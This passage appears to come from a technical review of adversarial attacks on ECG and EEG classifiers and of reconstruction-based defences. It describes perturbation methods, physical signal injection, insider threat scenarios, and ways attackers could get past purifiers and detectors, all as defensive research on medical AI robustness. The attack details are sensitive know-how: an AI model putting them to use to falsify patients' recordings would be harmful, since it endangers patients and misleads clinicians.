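They used this measure in place of the L2 norm in the Carlini-Wagner attack. They attacked a 34-layer network trained on the data that Han and colleagues used, choosing in advance which wrong class it should output. The attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of recordings for every combination of original and target class, compared with at least 95% for the L2 version. In an online study with 57 people, participants judged the smoother version closer to the original in 81% of comparisons. Three cardiologists gave every altered recording the same diagnosis as its original, though the test covered only 12 originals. The cardiologists noticed some of the changes but thought instrument noise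 might have caused them.

Lp norms also handle small shifts in timing poorly. The signals (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) contain the same spike one sample apart, yet their L2 distance is 1.41. Dynamic time warping stretches or compresses parts of one signal to match the other before measuring the distance, which in this case is zero. This is closer to how people compare lines. But doctors use the intervals between beats to help recognise irregular rhythms, so two ECGs that match closely after warping could still have different diagnoses.

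Chen and colleagues tried a differentiable form of time warping in their attack and found it impractical. Each step took 12.3 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for their smoothness measure, and the altered ECG still had suspicious spikes.

Jia and Liao allow much larger changes, arguing that clinicians dismiss jitter but may believe a plausible waveform. Their attack adds the same perturbation, called a universal perturbation, to every recording. It can change a sample by up to 0.1 mV in some leads and 0.2 mV in others, its frequencies must stay below 15 Hz, and it is smoothed over about 50 milliseconds. It fooled the network it was designed for on 82.5% of recordings.

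They also tested a version that computed the perturbation first and smoothed it afterwards. It did almost as well on the original network, with 80.3%. On a second type of network, it fooled only 16.6%, compared with 58.1% when smoothing was part of the attack, but on a third type it did slightly better, with 34.8% compared with 31.0%. Including smoothing in the attack therefore did not consistently improve transfer.

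In 90.2% of its successes, the attack made the classifier report a heart attack. It did this by raising the ST segment, the part of the ECG trace between the QRS complex and the T wave, as a real heart attack can. A cardiologist who saw only the altered recording might therefore agree with the classifier. The recording may then not meet the definition of an adversarial example, which assumes that a person would still give the altered input its original label.

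### One perturbation for many EEGs

An attack on a live signal has to start before the signal is complete, so the attacker cannot tailor the perturbation to it. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019) solved this problem in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* by computing a single template v in advance:

min over v of ( average over x of log p_y(x + v) ), subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ 0.2

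Here p_y is the classifier's probability for the class it originally predicted for x. Gradient descent lowers this probability across all training recordings at once, and the attacker can then add v to any new recording as soon as that recording starts.

The tests covered three tasks: detecting the P300, a response about 300 milliseconds after a person sees an image they were waiting for; detecting the brain's reaction to feedback that a computer had made an error; and identifying which of four movements a person was imagining. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, for the EEGNet network trained and tested on data from the same person. The noise had the same maximum amplitude as the template.

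| Task | Channels | Samples per second | Clean | Random noise | Template | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | 32 | 256 | 79% | 79% | 50% | 50% |
| Error feedback | 56 | 200 | 73% | 64% | 50% | 50% |
| Imagined movement | 22 | 128 | 61% | 48% | 25% | 25% |

The template reduced EEGNet to chance-level performance in all three tasks, usually by making it assign recordings to a rarer class. The template was also small, with about one-eleventh the amplitude of the recordings in the P300 test on people whose data were not used in training.

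Attacks transferred unevenly between networks. On the imagined-movement task, the accuracy of a network called ShallowCNN fell from 74% on clean recordings to 63% with a template made for EEGNet and 35% with one made for a third network. Adding the same waveform to every channel would be easier in practice, but it had no effect on ShallowCNN in this task.

Later attacks gave attackers finer control. According to the review *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), researchers have used fixed templates to make two kinds of brain-controlled speller type any character the attacker chose. *Perturbing BEAMs* (2023) describes attacks on epilepsy classifiers whose inputs are maps of electrical activity across the scalp instead of raw EEG.

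### Attacks through public EEG models

Many developers now build EEG classifiers on a public encoder, a network that turns a signal into a list of features and has been trained on large collections of recordings. Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) showed in *SW-ProxyCE* that an attacker can exploit the encoder without any access to the finished classifier, not even to send it inputs.

The attacker collects 20 labelled recordings for each class and runs them through the encoder. After rescaling the features so that ordinary variation within a class does not dominate, the attacker averages them to get a typical feature vector p_c for each class c. For a new recording x with rescaled features z(x) and true class y, the attack makes one FGSM step to increase the loss

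−log( exp(s_y) / Σ_c exp(s_c) ), where s_c = cos( z(x), p_c )

The cosine measures how closely the direction of the recording's features matches that of class c's features. Increasing the loss moves the recording away from its true class and towards the others.

With a budget of 0.1 standard deviations, the attack lowered balanced accuracy by an average of 22.9 percentage points across 36 tests with three general-purpose encoders, compared with 5.9 points for an earlier attack that ignores the classes. The newer attack lowered it by an average of 31.8 points when the developer had left the encoder unchanged and 14.0 points when they had retrained it for the new task. Seizure detectors with retrained encoders lost between 3 and 22 points.

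In those tests, the attacker's labelled recordings came from the same data set as the developer's. Cong and colleagues therefore repeated the imagined-movement test with 74 recordings per class from one person in a different data set, and accuracy still fell by an average of 16.7 points. All these attacks altered stored data, so they don't show whether an attacker could add the perturbation during a live recording.

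### Adding a perturbation to a live signal

Chen and colleagues simulated some of the obstacles to a live attack. An attacker does not know exactly when a recording starts, and ECG devices filter out slow drift and interference from mains electricity. The researchers used expectation over transformation to average over random time shifts, and removed the filtered frequencies from the perturbation during optimisation. They generated each perturbation from one recording and tested it on 100 others of the same class, with 200 random shifts. For each pair of classes, between 97.5% and 100% of the tests succeeded. They also set a minimum perturbation size, which made the attack more likely to work on unfamiliar recordings. Shortening the perturbation from 30 seconds to as little as 5 reduced its success considerably in most cases.

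A test with real hardware was much less successful. Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, connected a signal generator to the wiring of an ECG sensor on a healthy volunteer's chest. The generator measured the heart's rhythm for five seconds, then added a prepared waveform to each beat. In simulation, one waveform made the classifier report a type of premature beat 65% of the time. On the volunteer, 40 injections over two minutes produced only about five extra false reports. A waveform for another type of abnormal beat produced about three. Ono and colleagues thought hardware noise and errors in matching the length of each beat might have weakened the attack. The injected waveforms were also large enough for an ECG specialist to notice.

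In *Brain-Hack* (2023), Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma used radio waves to inject false brain signals into EEG equipment and take control of a brain-computer interface. They described it as the first remote attack on an EEG device at the physical level and warned that it could also lead to severe misdiagnoses. A team that includes Xiali Hei of the University of Louisiana at Lafayette also injected signals into EEG recordings and misled several machine-learning models.

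An attacker could also leave the equipment alone and change what the user sees. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2022) found in *Adversarial Stimuli* that minor visual changes made an imagined-movement interface less accurate across all participants (p = 0.0003), with a larger drop under stress. They described these experiments as preliminary.

### Who could alter a recording

The table compares possible points of attack.

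| Where | Who could do it | What they need | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen in front of an EEG user | whoever controls the display | no access to the EEG data | preliminary tests on people |
| Electrodes and cables | someone with a radio transmitter | a position within range | laboratory test on an EEG device |
| Inside or attached to the device | patient, hospital staff or manufacturer | physical access and knowledge of the classifier | wired test on a volunteer |
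| Transmission to a cloud service | hacker | a way to intercept and change the data | attacks on stored data sets |
| Stored file or insurance claim | doctor or other insider | permission to edit the file | attacks on stored data sets |

Money is the most likely motive in the scenarios that Chen and colleagues and Ono and colleagues describe. A doctor could make a patient look ill to justify an expensive procedure, or a patient could hide an irregular rhythm to avoid paying for treatment. Insurers and pharmacies may have the most to gain, but they have little access to devices and would need an accomplice. Ono and colleagues concluded that hospital staff were the most plausible attackers, because they handle the equipment and might know how the classifier works.

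An insider who can edit a file might not need an adversarial example, since substituting another patient's ECG would be simpler. Chen and colleagues respond that ECGs are almost as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could catch a substitution by comparing the file with the patient's earlier recordings. An ECG with a small perturbation would pass that check. This advantage matters only if the insurer keeps earlier recordings and relies on an automatic diagnosis.

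These studies used stored data, simulations and laboratory equipment, and none describes an attack on a patient receiving care. According to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), Han and colleagues acknowledged that a hacker would struggle to repeat their attack on data from a real device, but they still recommended testing such systems before approval.

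### Natural noise may be the more pressing danger

For most patients, ordinary noise is probably a greater risk than a deliberate attack, because it needs no attacker and affects recordings every day. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* describes noise and interference as established causes of error in ECG diagnosis by both clinicians and automated systems. In Ono and colleagues' experiment, the classifier mislabelled about 12 of the volunteer's normal beats every two minutes without any attack, more than twice as many as the best attack added.

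Random noise can reduce a classifier's accuracy as much as an attack does. Liu and colleagues tested an older type of classifier for imagined movement, which was 58% accurate on clean recordings. Random noise reduced its accuracy to 27%, and attack templates of the same amplitude reduced it by about as much.

But their neural networks usually coped well with noise no larger than the template. A classifier that passes a noise test may therefore still fail under attack, so hospitals need to test against both noise and attacks.

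### What smooth perturbations mean for a reconstructor

A reconstructor trained to remove independent random noise learns to rely on such noise changing abruptly from one sample to the next. Suppose it replaces each sample with the average of 15 neighbouring samples, which cover 50 milliseconds at 300 samples per second. This reduces independent noise to about 26% of its original size but leaves a perturbation that is constant over those samples unchanged. Averaging over a longer stretch would remove more of the perturbation but also blur the QRS complex.

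Filtering by frequency has the same limitation. The movement artefacts that Ono and colleagues list lie between 1 and 10 Hz, and Jia and Liao's perturbation stays below 15 Hz. Much of the heartbeat's energy is also in this range, so a filter that removed everything there would damage the ECG.

Adding a little random noise is not a reliable defence. Han and colleagues added noise to a smooth adversarial example and smoothed the resulting perturbation. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the classifier was wrong every time. Across the test set, they could produce adversarial examples this way for 87.6% of the recordings they had successfully attacked. The smoothing removed much of the added noise, so stronger disturbances might be a better defence.

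A trained autoencoder or diffusion model can do more than average or filter a signal, because it learns what whole heartbeats look like. It may identify a smooth bump in the wrong place as unnatural, especially if it was trained on such perturbations. But real patients also have raised ST segments, so a good ECG model must be able to reproduce them. A forged one could therefore be an on-manifold adversarial example, with a reconstruction error too small to trigger a detector. *CPR* (2025), a paper from Liao's group, describes ECG purifiers as blind denoisers that often fail against perturbations of this kind.

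## What reconstruction does to a heartbeat

Suppose a hospital has a classifier f that labels each heartbeat in a single-lead ECG and plans to put a reconstruction model g in front of it. The designers must choose how to divide the recording, which beats to train g on, how long its latent code should be, what loss to minimise and when to reject a beat. A poor choice can spoil unattacked recordings, which are almost all of the recordings in a hospital.

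Seo, Park and Kim (2026), in *A Deep Learning Framework Based on Denoising and 2D Image Encoding*, built a similar system to remove noise. They put one autoencoder in front of nine beat classifiers and kept the patients in the training and test data separate. Their recordings came from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, which holds 48 half-hour ECGs from 47 people, with an expert label for every beat. They grouped the beats into five classes:

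- normal beats
- supraventricular beats, which start in or near the heart's upper chambers, usually too early
- ventricular beats, which start in the lower chambers
- fusion beats, in which a normal and a ventricular beat merge
- paced and unclassifiable beats

### Cutting out each beat

A defence that works beat by beat must first find each R peak, the tip of the QRS complex, and cut a window around it. Windows aligned to the R peak are much easier to reconstruct. Dubatovka and Buhmann (2022), in *Automatic Detection of Atrial Fibrillation from Single-Lead ECG Using Deep Learning*, compared autoencoders on about 318,000 heartbeats from the competition data that Han and colleagues had used in their attack. With a 16-number code, an autoencoder whose windows always started at an R peak had less than a quarter of the average error of one whose windows could start anywhere.

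However, alignment depends on finding the peaks correctly. Under the heaviest noise in Seo and colleagues' tests, 58% to 78% of the peaks an automatic detector reported were false. Their own system avoided this problem by using expert-marked peaks, which a new patient's recording would not have. An attacker who knows the design could also target the peak detector, since a misplaced window gives g an unfamiliar input.

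Seo and colleagues also flipped any beat whose central part was negative on average, so that all beats would point the same way. In one patient's recording, this rule treated beats differently before and after about the 12-minute mark. One classifier's accuracy was 11.8% before that point and 80.4% after it, although nearly all the beats were normal.

The autoencoder received 4.1 seconds of signal, almost five beats on average, but the classifiers received only the central 0.77 seconds, to keep out neighbouring beats of other classes. Such a short window contains little information about timing, which helps doctors recognise supraventricular beats. Seo and colleagues thought this might partly explain why none of the nine classifiers found more than 19% of these beats on average.

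Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *TFCDiff*, warn that joining separately cleaned beats often distorts the intervals between them. They therefore trained a diffusion model on ten-second stretches of signal, which also removes the need to find each beat first.

### Training beats and code length

MagNet and Defense-GAN learned from clean examples of every class. ECG designers might prefer to train g only on normal beats, which are plentiful and don't need sorting by disease. But if g is trained without ventricular beats, it may make one look too normal, or reproduce it so badly that the detector rejects it. Training on every class reduces both risks, but it also teaches g to reproduce signs of disease that an attacker has forged.

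The length of the latent code involves a similar trade-off. In Dubatovka and Buhmann's tests with aligned windows, a code of eight numbers was too short to reproduce every wave accurately. Sixteen numbers were much better, and 64 reduced the average error by a further 39%. But without alignment, going from 32 to 64 numbers made the error 14 times as large, and one reconstruction had two R peaks in a single beat. A longer code can also preserve more of an attacker's perturbation.

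A reconstruction can match an ECG well overall and still lose detail. In *Time Reversal Fusion for ECG Reconstruction Before and After Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chui and colleagues (2026) used networks that compress seven seconds of a 12-lead ECG, or 33,600 values, into 100 numbers. The average of two networks' outputs had a correlation of 0.96 with the original. But between 40 and 100 Hz, the error had about half the power of the signal, and about 6% of the original R peaks had no match in the reconstruction within 50 milliseconds.

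It is unclear how much the high-frequency error would affect a diagnosis. Li and colleagues discard everything above 50 Hz because most of the diagnostic information in a normal ECG lies below that. Liu and colleagues used only ECGs automatically labelled "normal", so their results do not show how well the networks would reproduce signs of disease.

### What an average error hides

Most reconstructors learn by minimising the mean squared error or something close to it, which gives every sample equal weight. As an example, a simplified beat of 192 samples, recorded at 250 samples per second, might have a P wave 0.15 mV high lasting 100 ms, a QRS complex 1 mV high lasting 80 ms, and a T wave 0.3 mV high lasting 160 ms. If the P and T waves are half sine waves and the QRS complex is a triangle, different changes to the beat produce the following errors.

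| Change to the beat | Total squared error (mV²) | L2 norm (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| QRS complex arrives one sample (4 ms) late | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| ST segment rises by 0.1 mV for 80 ms | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| P wave disappears | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Attacker moves every sample by 0.01 mV | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The late QRS complex would rarely matter, but the raised ST segment could suggest a heart attack, and a missing P wave is one of the main signs of atrial fibrillation. The three errors are similar in size, so any reconstruction bound η that allows the first must also allow the other two. The beat without a P wave still has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original, where 1 means an identical shape.

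The last row uses 10 microvolts, the limit that earlier ECG attacks typically stayed within. This perturbation is much smaller than the other changes, so a detector based on reconstruction error could easily miss it unless g is extremely accurate.

Li and colleagues measured how well several denoisers preserved individual waves. They added recorded noise to clean ECGs, denoised the result and used software to locate each wave. The table compares these locations with those in the clean ECGs. The F1 score accounts for both missed and false detections, and 100% is perfect.

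| Signal | P wave, F1 | P wave, timing error | R peak, timing error | T wave, F1 | T wave, timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | 88.6% | 85 ms | 29 ms | 69.7% | 289 ms |
| DeepFilter (convolutional network) | 86.3% | 118 ms | 20 ms | 64.9% | 347 ms |
| TCDAE (autoencoder) | 93.7% | 64 ms | 9 ms | 84.3% | 159 ms |
| DesCoD (diffusion model) | 93.4% | 61 ms | 12 ms | 83.1% | 172 ms |
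| TFCDiff (diffusion model) | 94.7% | 62 ms | 7 ms | 90.2% | 104 ms |

DeepFilter improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 8.9 decibels on average, a nearly eightfold reduction in the power of the error. R peaks could be located more accurately in its output than in the noisy input, but P and T waves were harder to find. Average scores can also hide large errors at single points. TCDAE and DesCoD had the same average cosine similarity, 0.952, but their largest deviations from the clean signal averaged 0.32 mV and 0.53 mV, both larger than the P wave in the example above.

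Checking the trace by eye is also unreliable. In one example from *Enhancing AI-Based ECG Delineation with Deep Learning Denoising Techniques* (2026), noise caused 187 errors in marking and labelling the waves, and conventional filtering increased the number to 306. Learned denoisers often gave better results even though their output looked less smooth. Published examples can also make a method look better than it is. *From one to twelve*, which describes a network that generates 11 ECG leads from a single one, shows a case with a correlation of 0.91 but reports 0.673 for the whole test set.

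Reconstruction can do the most harm when there is little to repair. Seo and colleagues trained their autoencoder with a loss designed to preserve the shape of the beat:

1.0 × (error over the whole window) + 0.25 × (error in the differences between neighbouring samples) + 1.5 × (error over the central 0.77 seconds)

Each error is a mean square. The second term penalises blurred slopes, and the third gives extra weight to the part the classifier receives. The autoencoder reduced the error in R-peak height by about two thirds under the heaviest noise, but made it more than 2.5 times as large under the lightest. The correlation between the original and reconstructed P waves also fell, from 0.89–0.99 to 0.62–0.65, although Seo and colleagues considered their P-wave measurements less reliable.

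A better denoiser can avoid most of this damage. *A Paralleled Multi-Task Learning-Based Framework for Single-Lead ECG Fine-Grained Noise Localization* describes one that slightly improved recordings that already had very little noise. Its output still differed from the clean signal by about 40 microvolts, four times the 10-microvolt attack limit.

According to the review *From wrist to heart*, most studies of ECG pre-processing report signal measures of this kind instead of clinical outcomes. But Li and colleagues ran a more practical test, in which the same classifier had a higher F1 score on real recordings from a wearable device after cleaning than before.

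### Retraining the classifier

If g changes all beats in a consistent way, f can learn to allow for the change by training on reconstructed beats. A classifier trained on Defense-GAN's reconstructions of clothing did this. Seo and colleagues also trained their classifiers on cleaned beats.

Retraining cannot recover information that g has removed. If g turns a fusion beat and a normal beat into the same output, no classifier can tell them apart afterwards. Retraining also changes f, so the makers of a medical device would have to validate the new classifier.

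### Disease, loose electrodes and attacks

A detector that rejects beats with a large reconstruction error treats that error as a sign of an attack, but ECG researchers already use the same measure to find disease and noise. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in ECG Signals Using Denoising Autoencoders*, Russo, Silvestri and Tibermacine trained autoencoders on normal beats only and flagged any beat whose error exceeded a threshold. Their best model separated normal from abnormal beats with 97.73% accuracy. However, they set the threshold using the errors of abnormal beats, which a designer preparing for unknown diseases could not do.

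Dubatovka and Buhmann used the average reconstruction error of a recording's beats to find recordings too noisy to classify, which made up 3.3% of their data. This achieved an AUC of 0.91, where guessing would give 0.5. A hospital that treated every large error as an attack would therefore also reject many recordings from patients who are sick or have a loose electrode.

Detection and repair can also require different models. Dubatovka and Buhmann's best noise detector was not their most accurate reconstructor. In Russo and colleagues' tests, one autoencoder gave nearly every beat the same latent code but still detected abnormal beats with 94.5% accuracy. Such a network can only return nearly the same beat each time, presumably a typical normal one. Abnormal beats differ from it more than normal beats do, so the reconstruction error helps detect them. But if the network were used as a reformer,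 it would replace every patient's heartbeat with nearly the same one.

MagNet's second kind of detector compares the classifier's outputs before and after reconstruction, which helps with one of these dangers. If g turns a ventricular beat into a normal one, f should give different outputs for the two versions, and the detector can reject the beat instead of passing on the false normal result. This works only if f classified the original beat as abnormal.

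### Rare beats and unfamiliar patients

Seo and colleagues' training set contained 64,777 normal beats and 423 fusion beats. Fusion beats made up 0.55% of the total, so if all beats start with similar errors, doubling the error on every fusion beat raises the average loss by only 0.55%. Training therefore does little to correct a reconstruction function g that reproduces fusion beats badly.

A diffusion model can also turn a rare beat into a common one. The training set has 153 normal beats for every fusion beat. Suppose the input is a fusion beat, the nearest normal beat is at a squared distance of 2 on the model's scale, and the two beats are equally typical of their classes. Under the formula that Kassis and colleagues quote for an ideal model, the model is about 53 times as likely to return the fusion beat as the normal one when there is little noise (α = 0.9). With more noise (α = 0.5),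 it is about 56 times as likely to return the normal one.

GANs are also prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output. *Generative Adversarial Networks for Modeling Bio-Electric Fields in Medicine* (2026), a review, lists it among the main problems of GANs and notes that recordings of disease are much scarcer than normal ones. If Defense-GAN's generator never produces fusion beats, its search can only return the closest beat of another kind.

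Eight of the nine classifiers recognised none of the fusion beats in the test set, and the ninth recognised 1.6% on average. Seo and colleagues tried repeating rare beats during training and giving them more weight, but neither did better on the validation data than leaving the classes unbalanced. The result does not show how much of the failure was due to reconstruction, because the test set contained only 16 fusion beats and they did not run the classifiers without the autoencoder.

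A more encouraging result comes from *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* (Lim, Hicks and colleagues, 2026), which used autoencoders to remove the interference that chest compressions cause in an ECG. The training data contained no ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm from the heart's lower chambers. Even so, after one pass through an autoencoder, a defibrillator's algorithm identified 89% of ventricular tachycardia recordings as needing a shock, up from 69%. The network has a connection that carries detail around the compressed code. This connection may help preserve unfamiliar rhythms, but in a defence it could also carry an attacker's perturbation.

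Models of normal beats can also work on new patients. *A Novel Temporal Generative Adversarial Network for Electrocardiography Anomaly Detection* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2022) trained a GAN on normal beats from ten recordings and tested it on 2,005 beats from other patients. The GAN's discriminator separated normal from abnormal beats with an AUC of 0.959, but this doesn't show that the generator could reproduce a new patient's heartbeat.

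Putting beats from the same patient in both the training and test data hides these difficulties, because g and f may already have been trained on that person's heartbeat. Seo and colleagues made this mistake in an earlier evaluation. Correcting it, along with other errors, substantially lowered their results.

### A day of heartbeats

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which MagNet used on handwritten digits, a detector that checks each heartbeat would wrongly reject about 100 of the roughly 100,000 beats in a day, or one every 14 minutes. A detector that checks ten-second windows would wrongly reject about nine of the day's 8,640 windows, or one roughly every three hours. Checking windows would interrupt the recording less often but lose about the same amount of it, because each window contains 11 or 12 beats.

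These figures also hold only if the patient resembles those whose recordings were used to set the threshold. If the detector rejects 5% of beats from a patient whose heartbeat is unusual but healthy, it will reject 5,000 beats a day.

The amount of computation needed for reconstruction varies even more. At 2,000 forward passes through the generator per input, Defense-GAN would need 200 million forward passes for a day's heartbeats, and as many backward passes. Reconstructing ten-second windows instead of single heartbeats would reduce this to about 17 million of each, but the generator would have to produce a longer and more varied signal. The table scales published running times to a 24-hour recording.

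| Reconstructor | Hardware | Time per input | Time per day of ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' autoencoder, 12 leads | data-centre graphics processor | 1.2 ms per 7 s | 15 seconds |
| Li and colleagues' diffusion model, one run | desktop graphics processor | 44 ms per 10 s | 6 minutes |
| Lim and colleagues' two autoencoders | server processor | 112 ms per 14 s | 12 minutes |
| Li and colleagues' diffusion model, average of ten runs | desktop graphics processor | 437 ms per 10 s | 1 hour |
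| Defense-GAN, as Li and Ji timed it on images | graphics processor | 440 ms per beat | 12 hours |

The hardware differs, so the table gives only a rough comparison. All of these methods could keep up with one patient, but a hospital monitoring 50 patients would need at least 25 such processors to run Defense-GAN on every beat. A watch or defibrillator has far less computing power than any of the machines in the table.

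### Better generators and losses

One way to protect rare beats is to give each class its own generator. Jang and colleagues' experiments with points in a plane suggest that this would prevent many bad reconstructions. But the class of a new beat is unknown, so the defence has to run every generator and keep the closest match. Choosing a generator is then a kind of classification, which an attacker can target. A generator for fusion beats would still have only a few hundred examples to learn from, and a disease outside the listed classes would have no generator.

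A generator trained on one patient's own recordings could reproduce an unusual but healthy heartbeat more accurately. It would need clean recordings from that patient, which an emergency department may not have. It could also be dangerous if the patient's condition changed. During a heart attack, a detector might correctly flag the change in the ECG, but a reformer used without a detector could restore the patient's old, healthy ST segment. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier researchers have used personalised GANs to make training examples for patient-specific classifiers. This use is safer because it does not alter the patient's recording.

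A loss could also give each wave its own weight. In the simplified beat above, the P wave accounts for only 3% of the total squared signal. If the loss measured the relative error of the P wave, QRS complex and T wave separately and averaged the three, erasing the P wave would produce a third of the loss that erasing all three would. This needs training data with the boundaries of each wave marked. It also needs an exception for atrial fibrillation, which has no P waves, because a model trained to preserve them might add one.

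### Withholding a decision

The remaining option is to refer doubtful beats to a person, who should see the original recording as well as the reconstruction. At 100 false alarms per patient per day, these reviews would be a heavy burden on hospital ward staff.

Lim and colleagues tested a way to withhold doubtful decisions in a defibrillator. Rescuers normally have to stop chest compressions for 8 to 20 seconds while the device decides whether to give a shock. In their system, an autoencoder first cleans the ECG, and an approved algorithm decides whether to give a shock. A second autoencoder then cleans the signal again. If the first decision was to shock, the system uses one trained mainly on rhythms that need a shock. Otherwise, it uses one trained mainly on other rhythms. The algorithm then decides again, and if the two decisions differ, the system gives no decision.

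Like MagNet's second kind of detector, this system treats a change of answer as a warning, but both answers it compares are for cleaned signals. Lim and colleagues leave undecided recordings out of their accuracy figures. The table includes them to show what happens to every 100 recordings of each rhythm. Ventricular fibrillation is a chaotic rhythm that also needs a shock.

| Rhythm | Wrong after one cleaning | Wrong after two | Undecided after two | Right after one | Right after two |
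|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 98.8 | 98.1 |
| Ventricular fibrillation | 5.9 | 2.3 | 6.7 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 10.7 | 4.8 | 11.3 | 89.4 | 83.9 |

The rule more than halved the wrong answers for both dangerous rhythms, but it withheld some correct ones. About half of the undecided recordings of ventricular tachycardia would have received the right answer after one cleaning. Always accepting the second decision barely helped, raising the share of correct answers for ventricular fibrillation from 94.1% to 94.6%. The second cleaning was therefore useful mainly for finding doubtful cases.

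Patients with ventricular tachycardia were about nine times as likely to get no answer as those with a normal rhythm. When a defibrillator can't decide, it can try the next stretch of signal or ask the rescuer to pause compressions. Lim and colleagues added compression noise to clean ECGs at one fixed level, and expect more undecided cases in real emergencies. Two commercial systems that analyse the ECG during compressions leave about 28% and 30% of real cases undecided.

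Lim and colleagues designed the rule for accidental interference. An attacker who knew the rule could search for a perturbation that produces the same wrong decision both times, much as Carlini and Wagner searched for inputs that passed all of MagNet's detectors.

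## Evidence from ECG, EEG and other sensor signals

Five questions help in judging whether a defence protects an ECG or EEG classifier:

- Did the attacker have gradients through the whole defended system, or only through the bare classifier?
- If the defence makes random choices, did the attacker average over them?
- Did the test include smooth perturbations, which look more natural in a recording than jagged ones?
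- Did the training and test data come from different patients?
- How much accuracy did the defence cost on clean signals?

The 2025 paper *CPR* criticises existing ECG purifiers as blind denoisers. But no published study seems to have attacked MagNet or Defense-GAN end to end on ECG, EEG, muscle or pulse-wave recordings. The closest evidence comes from purifiers for audio and power-grid measurements, and from ECG and EEG defences that change the classifier instead of the input. These studies used different attacks, data and signal scales, so their accuracy figures cannot be ranked against each other.

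### GANs that classify heartbeats

Two ECG defences from 2021 have names similar to Defense-GAN's but work differently. In both, the GAN's discriminator is also the heartbeat classifier, and the generator only supplies extra beats for training. The trained system classifies the input recording itself rather than a reconstruction of it.

The discriminator in *ECG-Adv-GAN* (Hossain, Kamran and colleagues, 2021) has two outputs, one for the type of beat and one for whether the beat came from the generator. The generator takes a real beat, its class and random noise, and returns a slightly different beat. It is trained to produce beats that look real and stay close to the original. It is not trained to change the predicted class, so its beats are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, although the paper calls them that.

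On patients from the MIT-BIH database whom the network had not seen in training, its reported accuracy was 98.4% on generated beats and 97.7% on real ones. Four other networks, trained only on real beats, scored between 66.5% and 81.9% on the generated ones. Training on generated beats evidently helps a network classify similar beats, but this test did not include an attacker.

The flagging output wrongly flagged 17% of real beats when the training and test beats came from the same patients, and 36% when the test beats came from new patients. At the higher rate, a patient with 100,000 heartbeats a day would have about 36,000 false alarms daily.

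In the related paper *ECG-ATK-GAN*, Hossain, Kamran and colleagues (2021) used six established attacks and trained the discriminator on the attacked beats, which makes the method a form of adversarial training. They rescaled each beat to between 0 and 1 and set the perturbation budget to 0.1 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.01 for most others. The table gives percentages for MIT-BIH beats in four classes. The last column is calculated from the paper's results for each class.

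| Attack | What the attacker uses | Reported accuracy | Beats labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.2 | 97.8 |
| FGSM | gradients | 98.7 | 96.8 |
| PGD | gradients | 98.4 | 96.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner | gradients | 98.8 | 97.4 |
| Boundary attack | predicted labels | 93.0 | 85.8 |
| HopSkipJump | predicted labels | 71.9 | 43.9 |

The last two columns differ because the reported accuracy appears to be the average of four yes-or-no tests, one for each class. By that measure, a classifier that labelled every beat normal would score 95.5%. Under the HopSkipJump attack, which needs only the predicted labels, the classifier mislabelled more than half of the beats.

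PGD did far less damage than HopSkipJump, even though an attacker with gradients should do at least as well as one who sees only labels. Larger perturbations may partly explain HopSkipJump's greater effect, since Hossain and colleagues describe its signals as very noisy. They also describe making the attacked test beats before the final training, so the gradient attacks do not seem to have targeted the finished classifier. They did not try smooth perturbations, and they split the beats at random, which puts the same patients in the training and test sets.

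*Enhancing EEG Signal Classifier Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also uses a GAN to make training examples, in this case for an EEG classifier. The GAN produces new adversarial signals modelled on FGSM examples, and the classifier trains on both sets to avoid overfitting to a small number of examples. The paper reports a statistically significant improvement in performance and better robustness on a public set of imagined-movement recordings. As in the two ECG designs, the GAN does not repair inputs after training. FGSM is also a weak starting point, since image classifiers trained on FGSM examples had no resistance to PGD at large perturbation budgets.

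### Purifying speech before a deepfake detector

Deepfake detectors for speech face much the same problem as ECG classifiers. They look for faint traces of speech synthesis, which a purifier may erase along with the perturbation. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, therefore purify a recording strongly only if a gentler test suggests an attack. Their system works in three steps:

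1. Purify the recording v lightly with a diffusion model to get a copy v̂, and measure how far the detector's score falls: d = s(v) − s(v̂). A high score s means that the speech sounds genuine.
2. Flag the recording if d is greater than μ + γσ. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of d on recordings that nobody has attacked, and γ sets how strict the test is.
3. Purify flagged recordings again from the original, with much more noise, and pass all others to the detector unchanged.

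Like MagNet's second kind of detector, this gate compares the classifier's output before and after reconstruction, but it triggers a stronger repair instead of rejecting the input. Kayhan and Yan trained the diffusion model on both genuine and synthetic speech so it would learn to reproduce the traces the detector needs. An ECG purifier would need examples of disease in its training data for the same reason.

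Performance was measured by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts fake speech as often as it rejects genuine speech. Lower rates are better, and guessing gives 50%. Waveforms ran from −1 to 1, and PGD could change each sample by up to 0.005. The table compares PGD on the detector alone with an adaptive attack on the whole system, which combined BPDA with averaging over eight random runs at each of 20 steps. AASIST and RawGAT-ST are published detectors.

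| Defence | AASIST, detector attacked | AASIST, whole system attacked | RawGAT-ST, detector attacked | RawGAT-ST, whole system attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 64.2 | 21.0 | 23.3 |
| Coarser rounding of each sample | 4.1 | 16.7 | 9.2 | 20.0 |
| DiffPure | 9.2 | 26.7 | 9.3 | 14.2 |
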